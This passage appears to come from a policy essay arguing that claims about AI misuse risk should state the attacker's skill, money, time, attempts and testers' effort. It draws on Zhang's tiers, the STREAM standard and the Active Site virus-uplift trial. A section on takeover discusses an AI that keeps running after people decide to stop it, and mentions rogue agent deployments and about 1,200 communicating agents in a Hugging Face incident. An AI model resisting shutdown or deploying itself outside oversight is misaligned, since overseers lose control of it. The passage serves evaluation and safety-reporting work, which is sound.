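Zhang gives two examples of attackers with uneven profiles. One is a lone graduate researcher with relevant training, several months and little money. The other is a five-person criminal gang with money and technical skill, but only a few days and little knowledge of its target. A safety report could call both "moderately capable", yet assessing the threat from each requires a different test. The researcher would mainly want a collaborator, so Zhang suggests testing the model on planning tasks with participants who have PhDs. The gang would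 want to fill gaps in its knowledge quickly, so a test should measure how well the model helps with that.

The same label can describe very different attackers when definitions aren't shared. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes examining who might misuse a model, what the model can do and under what conditions. Its "moderately capable groups" have hundreds of researchers with PhD-level skills, which would put them in Zhang's top tier for organisation.

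Zhang points to a similar problem in finance. Six agencies rate companies on their environmental and social conduct, but the correlations between their ratings range from 0.38 to 0.71. More than a third of the disagreement arises because the agencies chose to assess different things.

The tiers for money and time draw on records of real attacks, mostly ordinary terrorism and cybercrime. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 at 2026 prices. An American database has usable dates for only 272 of its 1,360 cases, so those 272 may not be typical. About half of them took more than 95 days to plan, and a quarter took at least 286. The eight-week Active Site trial was shorter than most of these plots, although planning a bombing is very different from learning laboratory work.

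Zhang's scheme has no row for the number of attackers, the number of attempts each gets, what they learn from a failure, or the need for secrecy. It covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Standards for reporting tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, focuses on the test rather than the attacker. Its 28 criteria require a developer to name the type of attacker, the safeguards active during the test, the testers' methods and computing limits, and the uncertainty in the scores. The developer must also state what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it decided this before testing. It should predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, or over the next 12 to 24 months if it plans to release the weights.

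STREAM includes invented examples of good reporting. One describes a small group that has about $15,000 and whose members have at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. This is much better than "low-skilled", but it leaves out how long the group has and how often it can try. Another example reports that six researchers spent eight weeks on elicitation. At 40 hours a week, that is 1,920 hours, far more than one person could work in the several weeks that RAND allows for an OC2 operation. A reader could see from this that the testers put in more work than that attacker would.

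The STREAM standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion if the developer describes it fully. It applies mainly to benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026), Paskov, Lee and colleagues draw lessons from tests they ran at RAND. They describe how choices in designing, running, scoring and documenting a test affect what its result implies about risk. According to Zhang, two of their lessons are that evaluators should specify people's level and field of expertise and define the resources available to them. Even small differences in expertise or resources can have large, unexpected effects on performance. The lessons are about biology, so anyone making a claim about cyberattacks or takeover would have to adapt them.

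For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to state which weaknesses and attacker intentions they have considered, and what tools, skills and resources an attack needs. It also advises them to keep updating these assumptions, because attackers continue to find new uses for AI.

The forum acknowledges that existing company policies generally set no thresholds for how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use a model. It also acknowledges that the policies leave open how to treat help that is spread across many novices rather than concentrated in one attacker.

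The opening principles of the safety chapter in the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) call on companies to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to update their methods regularly. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company's analysis of how a harm could happen should inform the design of its tests. This gives outsiders a reason to ask whether testers tried as hard as the attackers in that analysis would. If the analysis describes a group with $1 million, a test with a $100 computing budget would be hard to defend.

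The code also requires testing by independent outside evaluators. A company can claim an exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested when the code came out that the chapter might still influence practice worldwide.

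### A short statement of the claim

These proposals suggest a form that would fit on a single page. The version below is a new proposal, not an existing standard, and nobody has tested it. Someone who claims that an attack is infeasible would state:

1. the outcome that the attacker supposedly can't reach, and what would count as reaching it;
2. the model, its version and the attacker's access to it;
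3. the attacker's skill with AI, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time;
4. how many attempts each attacker gets, and what they can learn from a failure;
5. how many attackers the claim covers;
6. the defences it relies on, such as a model's safeguards or staff who watch a network;
7. how hard the testers tried, in people, hours, money and methods;
8. the result, with the number of trials and a range of uncertainty;
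9. the date, and an event that would reopen the claim.

A claim that a threat is infeasible because it would break a law of physics doesn't have to include details about the attacker. Any other claim should include them, but they can be listed as "unknown" as long as nobody later reads that as "no danger".

Readers can see how far a claim of infeasibility goes beyond the evidence by comparing the attacker's resources with the testers' effort. For example, the claim might be about a team with a year when only one person tested the model for a week. The three reports examined in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* didn't describe elicitation well enough for readers to make this comparison.

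Zhang suggests two ways to narrow the gap. Testers can give the model hints for any step that a knowledgeable attacker could manage alone, so that the test doesn't end there. They can also give participants time to get used to the equipment and software.

The number of attackers needs its own entry because a claim can be reassuring about one person and alarming about a crowd.

The event that reopens a claim should be something people can recognise when it happens. "Major progress in AI" is too vague, but "a model completes this cyber range" would work. METR (2026) similarly advises AI companies to think in advance about which trial results would make them introduce new safeguards. A claim that relies on a benchmark may also need reopening when the benchmark stops being useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many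 biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains have been concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

### Rewriting a claim about novices

"AI does not help novices make viruses" is a tempting summary of the Active Site trial. The form shows how much it leaves out.

| Part of the statement | Entry for the Active Site trial |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A higher chance of completing three laboratory tasks that represent the core of producing a virus |
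| Model and access | Leading models from three companies in mid-2025, available only during laboratory sessions |
| Skill with AI | Mostly the bottom tier: prompts typed into existing products |
| Prior knowledge | The bottom two tiers: 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience |
| Organisation | One person working alone |
| Infrastructure | A fully equipped laboratory, which fits the second tier |
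| Money | No clear tier, because the materials were free |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Attempts and feedback | Unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, with no human guidance |
| Number of attackers | 77 people with AI, but no estimate of how many would try in reality |
| Defences | No safety classifiers and no need for secrecy |
| Testers' effort | Four hours of AI training, after which participants used the models as they liked |
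| Result | 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without; the ratio could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 (95% confidence) |
| Date and reopening event | June to August 2025; reopen when leading models stop making the mistakes that misled participants |

The entry for time shows why a tier isn't always enough. Eight weeks falls in Zhang's fourth tier, one to six months, but the 156 hours worked in that time are only about four weeks of full-time work. An attacker who worked full time for eight weeks would be in the same tier but put in about twice as many hours.

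A more accurate version of the claim would be: "In the summer of 2025, leading AI models probably did not multiply by more than about 2.6 the chance that a novice, working alone for 156 hours over eight weeks in a supplied laboratory, would complete three tasks that represent the production of a virus." This is much less memorable than the original, but also much harder to misuse. It leaves several questions open:

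- Did the models help a little, make no difference or do harm?
- Would a novice with a year gain more from AI?
- Would several people working together gain more?
- How much does AI help a trained biologist?
- Do models released since August 2025 help more?
- Could a novice find a laboratory and materials in secret, and then join all the stages together?

The short version also makes it easy to confuse "AI doesn't help" with "novices can't do it". Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, so at 95% confidence the true success rate for such people could be about 1% to 13%. Among a thousand similar novices with the same laboratory and eight weeks, about 10 to 130 might therefore complete the tasks. They would be succeeding at separate, harmless tasks in very favourable conditions, not at building a weapon, but "novices can't do it" is still a poor description of the result.

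Even the claim that AI doesn't help is doubtful for one task, growing cells. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of those without. Hong and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but found no significant difference on the other tasks. Comparing only the people who stayed can introduce bias if AI affected who dropped out. Still, 64 people remained in each group, and a determined attacker probably has more in common with them than with the people who left.

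The claim may already need to be reopened, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. We won't know how much current models help until somebody repeats the trial.

### Rewriting a claim about takeover

"People could always switch off a rogue AI" is much harder to put into this form. The outcome and the defences are clear enough. The outcome is that an AI keeps running after people have decided to stop it, and the defences depend on people noticing the problem and acting on it. But the claim doesn't specify a model, a time period or how many attempts the AI gets.

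Some parts of the form don't fit an AI attacker. Zhang's scale for technical sophistication measures how well a person can use a model, but here the model is the attacker. How much money it has depends on what it could earn, steal or persuade people to give it. Organisation and the number of attackers are also hard to separate, because an analyst could reasonably count the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated in the Hugging Face incident as one attacker or as 1,200.

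There is also no set of trials to calculate a success rate from. These gaps leave the word "always" unsupported, though they don't make a takeover likely.

METR's conclusion about rogue deployments inside four AI companies fits the form much better, because it specifies where the agents were running, what the companies would do and when the claim applied. It is still an expert judgement rather than a measured success rate. It also dates from early 2026, so a claim about current models needs a newer assessment.

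### What to publish and what to withhold

A detailed description of an attacker could help a real one. Most of the form carries little risk, because knowing that a tester had a year and $10,000 isn't enough to build a weapon. The dangerous details are how the testers worked, which defences they got past and where they failed. For example, a report that everybody failed at the same step would show an attacker where to look for help.

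STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details without losing marks if they give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Developers can also publish a sample test question with the dangerous parts removed, so readers can still judge how difficult it is.

The same approach would work for the proposed form. Developers could publish the outcome in general terms, the model and its version, and the attacker's skills, people, money, time and attempts. They could also publish the testers' hours, the number of successful trials, the date, and an event that would reopen the claim, chosen so that naming it reveals nothing dangerous. Only trusted reviewers would see the exact tasks, methods, transcripts, points of failure and weaknesses in the defences. The reviewers should say publicly what they saw, whether they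 agree with the conclusion and who paid them.

This still requires the public to trust the reviewers. Strong attackers also learn that nobody has tested the defences against them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a similar risk when it publishes an outline of its design basis threat. Keeping the limit secret would not weaken an attacker who exceeds it, and it would give governments and customers less chance to prepare.

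### Weak attackers and precise numbers

A company could fill in the whole form honestly and still choose an attacker who is bound to fail. STREAM mentions that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and a complete form wouldn't prevent the equivalent in AI. But critics could at least see from the form that the attacker was weak, and object.

Companies could also commit to an assumed attacker and a pass mark before testing, which would stop them from quietly choosing a weaker attacker after a bad result. STREAM asks whether a developer registered its interpretation in advance. Zhang proposes a public registry of attacker profiles and test results, with outside audits whenever a company changes its assumed attackers or releases a major model. These audits would be much more useful if the auditor could reject an unrealistic attacker profile, rather than only check that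 the company had provided a profile.

A company could still describe the attacker carefully in the form and then publish a careless headline, so the headline should describe the attacker too. "Our model gives no meaningful help to beginners working alone for a month" would be harder to misread than "Our model is safe".

Precise tiers can also make a guess look like a measurement. Budgets of $49,000 and $51,000 fall in different tiers, although the difference hardly matters. Zhang calls the top budget tier preliminary because there are few records of such expensive operations.

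Zhang's examples show how easy it is to pick the wrong tier. The graduate researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which matches the bottom tier, but the profile assigns the tier for someone who runs a model independently. The gang has "intermediate" technical fluency, but its profile assigns the tier above Intermediate. Readers can spot these slips because Zhang also describes both attackers in words. Developers should also describe the attacker in words, and give actual hours and dollars wherever they have them.

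Romero-Severson and colleagues object to another kind of false certainty. They would rather describe how people use AI than test for uplift, because they think regulators and designers don't currently need one unambiguous answer. This is good advice for a small pilot, but a company about to publish a model's weights faces a yes-or-no decision and needs an estimate of how large the uplift could be. The form should include the range of uncertainty and a short account of how people used the model.

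### Teams that can't afford strong testers

Few university groups or small companies could hire ten professional hackers for several months, but they don't need to if they claim only what they have tested. "Two graduate students failed in three weeks" is a modest claim, but it costs little to support and is useful to the next group. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* takes a similar view of biology tests. It ranks uplift studies as the strongest evidence of risk from AI, but still treats cheaper evaluations as important.

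A small developer can also compare its model with a stronger one that someone else has tested. If the stronger model can't do a task, the weaker one probably can't either. STREAM accepts this comparison for models that are not among the most advanced. It also warns that repeated comparisons with increasingly capable models can hide a dangerous level of ability, because each new model looks no worse than the last.

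Large trials will probably need shared teams. METR thinks the main barrier is a shortage of skilled people, especially people who can run the operations, rather than the cost. It recommends pooling efforts to build dedicated teams, which could test models for developers that can't run a trial themselves.

A small company that hasn't tested its open-weight model against a well-funded group should write "not tested" and make no claim about that group.
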